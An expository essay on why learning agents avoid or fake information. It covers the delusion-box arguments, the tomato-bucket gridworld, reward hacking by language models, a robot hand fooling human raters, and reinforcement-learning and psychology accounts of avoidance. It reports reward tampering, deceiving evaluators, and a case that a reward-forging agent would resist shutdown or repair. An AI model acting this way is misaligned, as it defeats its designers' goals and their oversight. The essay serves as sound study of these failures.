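The argument about the prediction-seeking agent depends on how fast the agent learns. Each wrong prediction rules out worlds that held at least half of its remaining probability. It therefore makes roughly log₂(1/ρ) mistakes before it can predict everything in a world to which it gave a prior probability of ρ, or about 20 if ρ is one in a million. But if it gave a prior probability of one in eight to the whole class of worlds that contain a delusion box, about three mistakes will convince it that it lives in one of them, long before it understands the room. It can then have the box put out an endless row of zeros and predict each one correctly, whereas it would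 make more mistakes if it looked at the room.

The knowledge-seeking agent does best when it makes its history as improbable as possible, which it does by ruling out as many worlds as it can. Observations that the agent wrote itself can't rule out any world containing a delusion box, because all such worlds would have produced them. To learn which of those worlds it is in, the agent needs observations from the inner environment. Ring and Orseau conclude that the optimal version of this agent will not use the box consistently, though it might try the box. They expect the learning version to behave similarly.

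### Faking the reward and losing sight of the world

What an agent loses by using the box depends on its utility function. The reward-seeking agent receives its reward as a separate number, so it can set that number to 1, let the rest of the observation through, and still see the dirt. The utility of goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents depends on the observations themselves, so these agents have to replace what comes from the room, which blinds them to it. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-seeking agent to a drug user, except that it can still reason and perceive. They think the blinded agents resemble human drug users more closely.

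A reward-seeker that can forge its reward has no reason to avoid bad news, because the news no longer affects its reward. The prediction-seeker shuts out good and bad news alike, since either could be something it failed to predict. Neither agent avoids a fault reading because it is bad. An agent would do that only if it couldn't forge its reward separately and seeing the fault lowered its reward.

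Hibbard remarks that the arguments about the box are written formally but are not complete proofs. Ring and Orseau acknowledge this and mostly present "statements" and "arguments" instead of theorems and proofs. The argument about the reward-seeker seems the most secure, because it needs little more than the inequality above. But the inequality is only relevant if P(DB) becomes high enough, and Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for that. A robot that has never found a way to change its own camera feed has no reason to set P(DB) near 0.9.

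They also suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it behaves as designed. That recommendation is hard to accept because, as Hibbard objects, the agent's utility function is very specialized, while designers need a method that works for many purposes. A knowledge-seeking robot in a dirty room would study the dirt without deluding itself about it, but would have no reason to clean it up. Hibbard's own remedy is to compute utility from the agent's learned model of the world.

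### When the agent can lose its code

Up to this point, nothing can harm an agent while it uses the box. Ring and Orseau then store the agent's program in the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it. They call this mortality, meaning that the agent dies when a change to its program stops it from pursuing its utility.

For comparison, they define a survival agent, whose utility is 1 at each step where its program is still the original one and 0 otherwise. They then put a reward-seeking agent with a delusion box into a simplified world, where its program either stays intact or turns into a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and always sets the box to output a reward of 0. While its program is intact, the reward-seeker sets the box to output 1. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its program is intact, which matches the survival agent's utility. Since both agents weight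 the future in the same way, their best actions are the same.

So a machine that has forged its reward may not be passive. Niven's addict starved in his armchair because the current made him neglect everything else, but a reward-seeker with a box neglects only its designer's goal. It can still see the room, and it has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off or repairing its reward, since either would end the 1s.

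The equivalence depends heavily on what the simpleton does. The reward-seeker counts future rewards even if a different program is running by then. If the replacement program left the box set to 1, the reward-seeker would lose nothing by being overwritten and would have no reason to protect itself. Ring and Orseau claim that real reward-seekers with a delusion box would behave like survival agents "under reasonable circumstances". This seems plausible if most accidents to a program also stop the supply of reward, but they demonstrate it only for the special case.

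A survival agent has its own reason to avoid information. Suppose it can choose act 0 or act 1, and in one of the worlds it considers possible, act 0 deletes its program for one step before the world restores it. Once the agent gives this world enough probability, it will never choose act 0 again. Act 0 may have been dangerous only at first and since become harmless or even useful, but the agent could learn this only by choosing it. Ring and Orseau point out that the agent then gets stuck in a simple routine forever and may miss information that would have helped it survive.

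This behaviour is compatible with Good's theorem, which applies only when making an observation does not itself harm the agent. Here, the agent may lose its program by observing. A robot could treat its gauge the same way if it had reason to think its owner scraps machines with bad readings.

The blinded agents face a harder problem if they can die. The prediction-seeking agent needs information about the room to stay intact, but any information it takes in could cause prediction errors. The goal-seeking agent could first find a safe place, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, and then use the box there. It could also pursue its goal honestly, unless that was too dangerous. The knowledge-seeking agent becomes more cautious too, but it gains nothing from surviving unless it learns.

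### Tomatoes under a bucket

These agents exist only in theory. The simulations by Majha and colleagues also did not settle whether an agent that learns by trial and error would discover such a shortcut. Leike, Martic and colleagues had already tested this with a simple garden in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017).

The garden is a small grid with tomato plants on some of its tiles. The agent waters a plant by walking onto its tile, and at every step each watered plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out. The agent's reward at each step depends on how many tomatoes look watered. A second score, which the agent never sees, counts the tomatoes that really are watered. One tile holds a bucket. While the agent stands there, the bucket covers its head and every tomato looks watered, so staying on that tile earns the highest possible reward.

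Leike and colleagues trained two learning algorithms in the garden. A2C adjusts its policy directly, using experience from the policy it is currently following. Rainbow estimates the value of each possible action and can reuse older experience. Both used small neural networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The researchers ran each algorithm 20 times for a million steps and dropped the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. They published the scores as learning curves without exact figures, but the curves clearly show that both algorithms reached a high reward and a poor hidden score, because they learned to use the bucket instead of watering the plants.

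The experiment shows that an agent can find a delusion box by trial and error, with no theory of its own sensors, but it doesn't show how easily this would happen elsewhere. The bucket was one tile in a grid of at most 10 by 10, so an agent moving at random would step on it quite often. The bucket also worked immediately and took no skill to use.

Leike and colleagues raise the objection that the test is unfair, since the reward gives the agent no way to know that the bucket is a trick and not an ingenious sprinkler that waters all the tomatoes at once. They reply that designers will often give real systems incomplete rewards, and that a faulty reward gives an agent no incentive to correct it. The objection is right that the agent did what its reward encouraged, but the tomatoes still go unwatered.

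The claim that a reward-seeker can forge its reward and still see the world assumed that the reward arrives as a separate number. In the garden, the reward comes from the picture, so the agent can only raise it by spoiling the picture, and then it can no longer see the plants. A robot whose score comes from its camera has the same problem.

The scoring rule determines whether the agent needs to fake an observation or only block its view. If it earned points for each healthy tomato in view, it would earn none with its eyes shut, so it would need a bucket with healthy tomatoes painted on the inside. If it instead lost points for each dry tomato in view, any bucket that blocked its view would work.

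### Language models in the same garden

Since 2017, the same grids have become a test for language models. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned them into text and gave them to four models released in 2025, without training the models on the task. The prompt contained the grid, the symbol for the agent and the four possible moves, but no description of the goal or the reward. Each model played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. These were the average scores in the tomato garden:

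| Model | Score for tomatoes that looked watered | Score for tomatoes that were watered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |
| Estimated maximum | about 55 | about 15 |

The large gaps for the two GPT models are weak evidence that the models exploited the observation channel, though Çağatan and Zhao consider them consistent with it. A model that knows neither the goal nor the reward can step onto the bucket tile by accident, and even the highest score is only about a quarter of the estimated maximum, so no model seems to have stayed there. In another grid, Çağatan and Zhao found that a model appeared to behave safely because it mistook the tile that could shut it down for an item to collect. A misunderstanding could just as well explain behaviour that appears unsafe.

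Their training experiments are more informative, though they didn't include the tomatoes. Models with 7 and 14 billion parameters learned to collect reward in a grid version of the boat-racing game by stepping back and forth on one tile. Their reward rose to about 22, while their hidden score, which measures progress around the track, ended near 0 out of a possible 50 or so. Before training, the models had shown no such gap. Çağatan and Zhao think the models were competent enough to find a rewarding strategy right away, then stopped exploring before they found a better one. If so, a trained model that started by watering the tomatoes might fail to discover the bucket for the same reason.

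### The robot hand

In the garden, the agent's own view determined its reward, but another early case involved the view of the people judging it. For *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to watch pairs of short video clips and pick the clip in each pair that showed better behaviour. A program learned to predict these choices, and the agent trained on those predictions.

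In a blog post about the work, OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The robot instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene that helped the human judges estimate depth.

The robot changed what the evaluators saw rather than deceiving itself, and it may have had accurate information about where its hand was. The effect on its reward was the same as a delusion box would have had. The robot didn't need any idea of people, cameras or deception, because ordinary training would make the position more common if clips with the hand in front of the object received better ratings. But this is a single anecdote, and OpenAI didn't report in its post how often the trick appeared or how much reward it earned. The white lines also solved the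 problem only for depth.

Leike and colleagues warned later that year that modified observations could remain a problem for agents trained on human feedback, even after enough training. Later work on language models supports the warning. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that training on human approval made models better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at the tasks. People checking an answer under time pressure are in much the same position as people watching a hand from one camera angle. When a language model grades its own work, as in an experiment described in a later section, the agent and the evaluator are the same system.

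### The dark room

The prediction-seeking agent resembles a well-known theory of the brain. According to the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free-energy principle, living things act so as to keep their long-run surprise low. *Surprise* is a technical term here. If an agent's model m gives an observation o the probability P(o | m), the surprise is

$$-\ln P(o \mid m),$$

which is 0 for an observation the agent was certain of, and increases as the observation becomes less probable.

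Critics of the theory raise the *dark room problem*, objecting that if the theory were right, animals would find a dark, unchanging room and stay there. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith repeats the objection in a recent book and takes it to show that perception and action must have some purpose besides reducing surprise. A review titled *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes his version and defends the theory against it.

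The defence goes back to *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012), which argues that surprise is always relative to a model, and that an animal's model includes expectations about the kind of life it leads. An animal that expects food, warmth and daylight would be very surprised to find itself in a dark room. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* states this formally. A dark room minimises H[S], the unpredictability of the animal's states taken by themselves, but the theory is about H[S | m], the surprise of those states given the animal's model. Natural selection can supply part of the model, such as an aversion to dehydration.

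Suppose an animal's model gives light a probability of 0.9 and darkness a probability of 0.1 at any moment. If its life matches these figures, its average surprise is

$$0.9 \times \ln\tfrac{1}{0.9} + 0.1 \times \ln\tfrac{1}{0.1} \approx 0.33.$$

Nothing changes in a dark room, but an animal that assigns darkness a probability of 0.1 has a surprise of ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3, at each moment it spends there, so it should leave. An animal with a bat's expectations might stay, and *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* uses the bat to make the same point.

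The reply works only if the animal's expectation of light stays fixed however much darkness it sees. Suppose the figure of 0.9 comes from ten earlier moments, nine light and one dark, and the animal updates it by counting. After 90 moments in the dark room, it puts the probability of darkness at 0.91, and the surprise has dropped to about 0.09. The room is now less surprising than normal life was, so the animal no longer has a reason to leave. An expectation of light that never changes works much like a preference for light.

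*The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark room as several related worries. One is whether a theory that covers everything an organism does still has empirical content. If researchers can explain any behaviour by adding the right expectation to the model, the theory rules out very little. Friston and colleagues show that minimising surprise doesn't entail sitting in the dark. But their explanation depends mostly on the organism's built-in expectations, and one needs separate evidence of what those are.

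The designer of an artificial agent would have to write those expectations, which is about as hard as writing a reward. The reply also doesn't address the delusion box. A robot with a fixed expectation of seeing a clean floor can fulfil it by mopping the floor or by looking at a picture of a clean one. If the expectation concerns only what the robot sees, the two sights are equally unsurprising.

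### Training agents to minimise surprise

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built agents that have no reward except the avoidance of surprise. The name stands for "surprise minimizing reinforcement learning". During each episode the agent keeps a running model p of the states it has visited so far, and its reward for reaching a new state s is

$$r = \log p(s),$$

so familiar states earn more than unfamiliar ones. The policy also receives the current settings of the model, which allows the agent to plan for changes in what it will find familiar. In the basic version, the model starts afresh in each episode and learns from whatever happens. These agents therefore lack the fixed expectations that are supposed to keep animals out of dark rooms.

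They nevertheless learned useful skills. In the falling-block game Tetris, an agent reached near-perfect play without ever receiving a point for it, because clearing blocks kept the board looking much the same, while letting them pile up kept producing new patterns. In scenes from the shooting game Doom, agents learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid sliding towards a cliff learned to brace itself at the edge. Agents that Berseth and colleagues rewarded for novelty did badly at the same tasks, piling up ever more varied blocks in Tetris and jumping off the cliff.

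This is because these worlds are unstable: they produce surprises unless the agent does something to prevent them. Berseth and colleagues measured this by comparing each agent with one that acted at random. In Tetris, seeking novelty raised the unpredictability of the states by only 1.5 on their scale, while minimising surprise lowered it by 11.9. In the maze game Berzerk, seeking novelty raised it by 17.2 and minimising surprise lowered it by only 2.9. They expect minimising surprise to do poorly in worlds like Berzerk, or the extreme case of the dark room, which stay fairly predictable if the agent does nothing in particular.

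The fault gauge lies between these cases. A robot that gives a fault a probability of 0.2 can expect a surprise of about 0.50 from reading the gauge, after which the outcome of the job is no longer in doubt. If it doesn't read the gauge, it can expect the same surprise later, when the job reveals whether there was a fault. The totals over a single job are therefore equal. Reading the gauge becomes better if an unrepaired fault leads to further unpredictable trouble, and leaving it unread becomes better if the robot never sees how the job turns out.

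An agent that minimises surprise may even look for information. In one maze, enemies chase the agent, and a room they can't enter lies behind doors whose positions change in every episode. The trained agent searches for the doors, accepting more surprise early on in exchange for much less later. Inside the room, nothing unexpected happens any more, rather as in a dark room. The agent explored enough to find the room only after Berseth and colleagues supplemented surprise minimisation with a bonus for visiting unfamiliar places.

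Later work has added a small surprise term to an ordinary reward. In a simulation of energy management, *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) reports that the term worked best with a weight of about 0.12 and made energy use more consistent. In this approach, the ordinary reward already covers the task, and the surprise term is needed only to help the agent avoid trouble.

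These experiments don't test what a surprise-minimising agent would do if it could block its own observations. The method assumes that the agent observes the full state of its world, and in most of the tests the agent could make its observations calmer only by making the world calmer. Berseth and colleagues note that the choice of which kinds of observation to include affects how surprised the agent will be. They treat this as the designer's choice, but an agent with a movable camera could make it itself.

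They also suggest that penalising surprise might protect against badly specified rewards, since an agent that exploits a loophole often behaves in unusual ways. In the tomato garden, the penalty would probably have the opposite effect. The plants dry out at random however well the agent waters them, but they look the same at every step when the agent is under the bucket, so an agent penalised for surprise would have another reason to stay there.

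## How trial and error can teach an agent not to look

The agents that learned to stand under the bucket didn't understand their own sensors, and a robot doesn't need to understand its gauge to stop reading it. It only has to repeat an action less often when the result is worse than it predicted. If the robot is overconfident, a bad reading may be the first result that is worse than it predicted, even when that reading lets it save the job.

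### How a prediction error changes a policy

Many reinforcement learning systems have two parts, a *critic* that keeps the value estimates and an *actor* that picks the actions. Suppose an action a takes the agent from a situation s to a new situation s′ and earns a reward r. With a weight γ on future rewards, the prediction error is

$$\delta = r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s).$$

The hat marks V̂ as the critic's estimate, which may differ from the true value V. The robot examples below use γ = 1. The critic corrects its estimate for s by a fraction of δ. The actor uses the same δ to change θ, the numbers that determine its policy:

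$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\delta\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

The last factor is the direction to move θ to make the action more probable in that situation, and α sets the size of the step. A positive error moves θ in that direction, and a negative error moves it the opposite way, making the action less probable.

This rule is the *one-step actor-critic* update. It evaluates an action using only the error that immediately follows. Later events can affect that evaluation only by first changing the critic's estimates.

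For a choice between two actions, the rule takes a simple form. Let p be the probability that the robot looks, and measure its preference for looking by the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On average, each job changes this preference by

$$\alpha\,p(1-p)\,(\delta_{\text{look}} - \delta_{\text{skip}}),$$

where the two δ's are the mean errors straight after looking and straight after skipping the gauge. The estimate for the situation before the choice enters both errors, so it cancels out. The robot drifts towards whichever choice leads to the higher estimate one step later, whether or not that estimate is correct.

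### The overconfident robot

Suppose the robot learned its estimates while its parts were new and nothing ever failed. The chance of a fault is now 0.2, but the robot still assigns a value of 10 both to its situation before checking and to starting the job without checking. It correctly values a reading that shows no fault at 10, and one that shows a fault, which it will then repair, at 6.

If the robot looks, its error is 10 − 10 = 0 when the machine is sound and 6 − 10 = −4 when it has a fault. The mean is

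$$0.8 \times 0 + 0.2 \times (-4) = -0.8.$$

If the robot skips the gauge, it goes from one situation that it values at 10 to another, so the error is 0. The disappointment comes only after the job, when the error is 0 if the machine was sound and −10 if it wasn't, with a mean of −2. A robot that starts with estimates of 8 has a different experience:

| Estimate for both situations | Choice | Mean error at once | Mean error after the job |
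|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Look | −0.8 | 0 |
| 10 | Skip the gauge | 0 | −2 |
| 8 | Look | +1.2 | 0 |
| 8 | Skip the gauge | 0 | 0 |

The overconfident robot therefore learns at first to look less. If it starts by looking half the time and α is 0.1, one bad reading reduces its probability of looking from 50 per cent to about 45 per cent. The robot with estimates of 8 learns to look more, because looking earns it the reading's value of 1.2.

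The overconfident robot can still recover. Each failed job lowers the critic's estimate of the value of starting unchecked, and on average the estimate approaches the true value of 8. Once it drops below 9.2, the average value of looking, the actor begins to favour looking again. This takes about five unchecked jobs on average if the critic corrects a tenth of each error, but about 51 if it corrects only a hundredth. In the slower case, an actor that learns much faster than its critic could almost have given up looking by then.

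The calculation also assumes that the robot already knows how to repair a fault. A robot that had never made a repair might value a bad reading at 0. Looking would then seem worth 8, no more than skipping the gauge. The robot would have no reason to look, even though it can learn to make repairs only by finding faults.

### When the correction fails

The robot recovers because it experiences the failed jobs and connects them to the unread gauge. If it doesn't do both, it may keep avoiding the gauge for a long time or forever.

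The outcome might come late. One-step learning has to pass the bad news back through the estimate for every situation in between, one at a time. A common remedy, which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015 as generalized advantage estimation, gives an action part of the credit for later errors too:

$$\hat A = \delta_0 + \lambda\delta_1 + \lambda^2\delta_2 + \dots$$

The weight λ lies between 0, which gives the one-step rule, and 1, which counts every later error in full. When the result of the job comes one step after the choice, skipping the gauge gets −2λ and looking gets −0.8, so even the overconfident robot favours looking from the start if λ is above 0.4. With λ at 0.9, it favours looking from the start only if the result comes within eight steps of the choice. Higher values of λ usually make the learning noisier.

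Some outcomes never reach the robot. It might hand over its work before anyone tests it, or each training episode might end when the job begins. The estimate for starting without checking then stays at 10, and the robot learns to look less each time it gets a bad reading.

The robot can also learn not to look even when it experiences every failure, because its critic can assign credit to the wrong thing. Suppose the critic keeps a single estimate J for starting a job, whether or not the robot has checked the machine. A sound reading leads to J and a bad one to 6, so looking leads on average to 0.8J + 1.2, while skipping the gauge leads to J. Looking therefore has the lower estimate whenever J is above 6. J averages over checked and unchecked jobs, so it will settle between 8 and 10, and one-step learning will permanently discourage looking. This happens because the critic credits the success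 of checked jobs to jobs in general. Counting every later error in full would solve the problem, as would a critic that remembers whether the robot looked.

The robot may also have stopped exploring. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the robot looks half the time and about 0.01 when it looks once in a hundred jobs. Even if its critic is now completely accurate, the robot relearns about 25 times more slowly at the lower rate, and it won't relearn at all if it never looks.

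Finally, the reward may depend on the reading itself, as with the 7-point penalty for bad readings. More experience won't teach that robot to check the gauge again, because it isn't making a mistake.

### Expected prediction error

In the robot's case, prediction errors are only a means of learning about reward. The psychologist Samuel Gershman has proposed an agent that pursues them for their own sake. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, asks how an agent could choose its own goals, and suggests that it should prefer goals from which it expects pleasant surprises. He defines the *expected prediction error* of a policy as

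$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta_0 + \gamma\delta_1 + \gamma^2\delta_2 + \dots\right].$$

This sum simplifies. Writing out the first few terms gives

$$\big(r_0 + \gamma\hat V_1 - \hat V_0\big) + \gamma\big(r_1 + \gamma\hat V_2 - \hat V_1\big) + \dots$$

Every estimate after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they all cancel. What remains is the sum of the rewards minus the initial estimate:

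$$U = V - \hat V$$

The derivation requires the estimates to stay bounded, and to stay fixed, or nearly so, while the agent adds up its errors.

An agent that maximises U loses interest in goals it has mastered. Once it predicts the reward correctly, V equals V̂ and U is zero, so it moves on to something it can't yet do. An agent that pursued only reward would stay at the end of a rewarding maze, or keep retracing the route to it, for as long as the reward continued. Gershman argues that maximising U also makes it hard for the agent to fool itself with rewards. If it made every situation rewarding, it would soon expect the reward and U would fall to zero. The agent could keep its expectations low, and so stay pleasantly surprised, by learning slowly, but Gershman replies that it would lose value by doing so.

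He then applies the formula to information and concludes that an agent whose estimates are too optimistic, which gives it a negative U, will tend to avoid information that might correct them. A pessimistic agent should seek information for the opposite reason. He finds this broadly consistent with data from people, pigeons and dopamine neurons.

But the conclusion doesn't follow from the formula alone. If V̂ stays the same whatever the agent does next, two policies can differ in U only if they differ in true value. For the overconfident robot, U is 9.2 − 10 = −0.8 if it looks and 8 − 10 = −2 if it doesn't, so looking is better by 1.2. With an estimate of 8, the figures are +1.2 and 0, and the difference is the same. The robot's optimism lowers both figures equally, so it gives the robot no reason to avoid the gauge. Gershman notes that maximising U is the same as maximising value up to a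 constant, which makes the claim about avoidance harder to understand.

Giving each policy its own estimate doesn't help in this example. If the robot correctly estimated the value of looking as 9.2 and overestimated the value of skipping the gauge as 10, U would be 0 for looking and −2 for skipping, so the robot would look.

Gershman also gives another interpretation of the claim, which comes closer to supplying the missing assumption. If an agent discounts prediction errors over time, it should put off negative ones as long as possible and get positive ones as soon as possible. The sum that defines U already discounts errors, but only by the same γ that appears inside each error, which is why everything cancels. To prefer delay, the agent must discount errors more steeply than it discounts rewards.

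Suppose each step of delay multiplies an error by an extra factor η below 1. Looking is then worth −0.8 to the overconfident robot and skipping the gauge is worth −2η, so the robot avoids the gauge if η is below 0.4. The calculation is the same as for λ, since both rules give less weight to later errors. Some optimism is harmless even under this rule. A robot that ignored all later errors would still look if its estimate were 9, because the reading would on average be better than expected.

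The claim works best for information the agent can't use. If the robot couldn't make repairs, both choices would have a true value of 8, and any η below 1 would be enough. A robot that expected more than 8 would put off the reading, and one that expected less would want it at once. The claim could also hold if the agent enjoyed its high estimate for its own sake, but that would be a belief-dependent reward rather than an expected prediction error. Gershman reports no simulations of this and says the framework has not yet been fully worked out as a practical algorithm.

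### The hot stove effect

The robot's trouble so far came from estimates that were too high. Estimates that are too low can also cause avoidance, and they last longer, because an agent that avoids something gets no evidence that it was wrong about it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

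The effect arises because an agent keeps choosing options it overrates and learns the truth about them, but stops choosing options it underrates, so those errors remain. Denrell and March argue that this biases learning against risky and new options, even if the learner doesn't dislike risk or novelty.

An agent doesn't have to stop looking completely for its beliefs to become biased. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives the example of a learner sampling an option whose payoffs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner takes two samples, then ten more if their average is positive and only one more otherwise. It then averages all its samples.

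Ten new samples dilute a first average of +1 to an expected 2/12, or about 0.17, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −2/3. High and low first averages are equally common, so the final average is biased downwards. Its mean is −0.141, and 58.7 per cent of learners end up below the true value of 0. Denrell proves that this bias occurs for any payoff distribution as long as a better first impression always leads to a larger second sample. The bias disappears as samples accumulate.

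Learners who start with correct probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule avoid only part of the problem. Their average belief is unbiased, but Denrell shows that when both the payoffs and the prior are normally distributed, most of them still end up with a belief below the prior mean. A minority end up far enough above it to balance the average.

The robot with the 5-point penalty still does slightly better by looking at its gauge. It gets 10 points after a good reading and 1 after a bad one. If it starts with the correct value of 8 for skipping the gauge, it might try the gauge five times and drop it for good if the average is below 8. Two bad readings bring the average down to 6.4, and about 26 per cent of such robots would get two or more and give up the gauge. Another third would get no bad readings and overestimate the value of looking at 10, but they would keep looking and correct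 the mistake. Without the penalty, a robot would give up the gauge only after three or more bad readings, which happens about 6 per cent of the time.

The hot stove effect doesn't always lead an agent to avoid information, though. Denrell finds a larger bias when rewards vary more, and they vary more for an unchecked job (10 or 0) than for a checked job without a penalty (10 or 6). After a few early failures, a robot could become too wary of unchecked work and read its gauge more often than it needs to. The effect favours avoidance mostly when a bad reading lowers the robot's reward at once and a failed job lowers it late or never.

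According to Denrell and March, the bias shrinks when the learner adapts more slowly or less precisely, or recalls its experiences less reliably. But the learner then also stays longer with options that really are bad. *Predator or provider?* describes a similar trade-off in a model of wild animals that meet both dangerous and harmless humans. Giving more weight to the latest encounter made the animals more likely to avoid humans altogether, and after that they couldn't learn to stay. Avoiding humans saves the animals' lives where many humans are hunters, but makes them miss opportunities where few are.

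Researchers disagree about how easily the effect appears in people. Denrell writes that it has good experimental support at the individual level. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) reports that the basic version, with a single uncertain option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory. Participants in that study explored more when trying an option was the only way to learn about it, so people may partly protect themselves by valuing the information they gain from trying.

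### Learning traps

In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) use the term *learning trap* for a stable false belief that forms even with extensive experience. The hot stove effect is one cause. They identified another in their earlier paper, and it works even when the outcomes involve no chance.

Suppose an option is bad only if it has both of two features. A learner that tries a few bad options may notice that they all have the first feature, and stop paying attention to the second. It then avoids everything with the first feature, including good options that lack the second, so it never finds out that the second feature matters.

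Rich and Gureckis tested this with 101 people who played beekeepers online. The bees varied in four ways, such as the number of legs and the pattern on the body, and only bees with a particular combination of two features were dangerous. Harvesting from a friendly hive earned 2 cents, a sting cost 10 cents, and avoiding the hive earned nothing. One group learned what was in a hive only if they tried to harvest from it, while the other group also learned what was in the hives they avoided.

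In a later test without feedback, the group that had learned with full feedback chose correctly 81.5 per cent of the time, against 71.5 per cent for the group that had learned only by harvesting. The harvest-only group's choices also fitted a single-feature rule more closely. On average, that group thought 35.8 per cent of hives were dangerous, while the full-feedback group thought 28.2 per cent were, a difference that was only marginally significant. The true figure was 25 per cent. The full-feedback group didn't earn significantly more, partly because a few of its members approached nearly every hive.

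The trap arises because feedback depends on the learner's choices, not because of the amount of feedback. In computer simulations, Rich and Gureckis gave one learner feedback only on options it approached, and gave another the same amount of feedback on randomly chosen options. Only the first developed a lasting bias. Selective attention hurt a learner that had to approach an option to learn about it, though it helped one with full feedback. In the 2018 paper's experiments, people fell into the trap despite interventions that Rich and Gureckis had expected to help.

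Young children seem to do better. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* (Liquin and Gopnik, 2021) used a similar task, in which people had to find out which patterned blocks would activate a machine and earn a reward. Trying a wrong block brought a penalty. Adults tended to settle on a rule based on one feature and stop testing it. Children aged 4 to 7 tried more blocks and more often learned the correct rule, though they played less efficiently. They expected the doubtful blocks to bring a penalty, just as the adults did, but tried them anyway. When Liquin and Gopnik gave each group the kind of evidence the other had collected, the adults learned like children and the children learned like adults. This suggests that the trap comes mostly from which evidence people collect and less from how they reason about it.

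Traps can also spread from one option to similar ones. In *Value generalization in human avoidance learning*, people avoided harmless stimuli resembling one that had come before pain or a loss of money, though less often than they avoided the original. After learning to avoid one unpleasant gauge, a robot that generalised this way could leave similar gauges unread too.

### Avoidance after the danger has gone

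Psychologists noticed long ago that avoidance can continue after the punishment has stopped, which seemed to contradict the theory of reinforcement. An animal that avoids a shock receives nothing, so nothing appears to reinforce the avoidance, and it should die out. In *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2006) list several proposed explanations. Some combine learned fear with learned action, and others rely on the animal's expectations about what would happen if it stayed. The simplest, in their view, is that avoiding something bad is itself a reward.

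Researchers scanned the brains of 16 people who chose between actions with a 60 or 30 per cent chance of winning a dollar, or of avoiding the loss of one. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region that responds to rewards, rose when people won money and when they avoided losing it. This fits the idea that relief works as a reward, but it doesn't explain why avoidance persists after losses stop. People in the experiment kept losing money, since even the better action failed 40 per cent of the time, and activity in one region can't show that relief maintained their behaviour.

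Prediction error helps explain how avoiding a shock can reinforce an action. Suppose an animal has learned that a light comes before a shock, and values the light at −10. If it jumps over a barrier to a safe place worth 0, its prediction error is 0 − (−10) = +10, which reinforces the jump even though the animal has received nothing. As jumping becomes reliable, the animal stops fearing the light and the error shrinks to zero. Jumping then stops gaining strength, but the only negative error weakening it comes from the small effort it takes.

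*Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which rodents received inescapable shocks about ten seconds after a light. The experimenters then let the animals jump to safety and switched off the shocks at the same moment. Over the next 20 trials, the rodents still jumped sooner and sooner. They kept jumping for many more trials, but by trial 270 they were staying past the time when the shock used to come.

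In a simulation of this, the moments between the light and the shock kept their bad values because the simulated animal had nearly always jumped before reaching them. Blocking the jump made it relearn quickly, because it then had to sit through the whole period without a shock. The values only had to recover enough for the animal to start staying voluntarily and learn the rest from experience. Therapists use the same method, *exposure with response prevention*, to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder.

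Suppose the robot lost 7 points for each bad reading until its designer dropped the penalty. It still values a bad reading at 6 − 7 = −1, so looking seems to be worth 7.8 and it prefers to skip the gauge. If it corrects a tenth of each error, two bad readings without the penalty raise that −1 to about 0.3, enough for it to prefer looking. Seeing two bad readings will take about 1,000 jobs on average if it looks only once in a hundred jobs, but about 10 if the designer makes it look every time.

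Moutoussis and colleagues also argue that avoidance can slow the correction of a belief but can't strengthen the belief. No agent avoids perfectly, and each time it slips and nothing bad happens, it should think the situation a little safer. Suppose an agent puts only a 10 per cent probability on a place being safe, and thinks that if the place is dangerous, half of all visits lead to harm. By Bayes' rule, one harmless visit raises the probability that it is safe to

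$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} \approx 0.18,$$

and five harmless visits raise it to about 0.78. This is why the rodents eventually stopped jumping.

An algorithm can remove even this slow recovery. Ameloot (2016), in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, designed one called A-learning, which permanently drops an action in a given situation after a single bad signal. He wanted a guarantee that value estimates couldn't give. In his example, an action alternates forever between earning 5 for a long run of trials and losing 10 for an equally long run. An agent that always gives its latest results a fixed weight will keep revising its estimate of this action's value, but A-learning drops the action the first time it does harm. This is sensible if the signal marks real danger. But if the signal were a bad reading on the gauge, the robot would never look again after the first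 fault it found.

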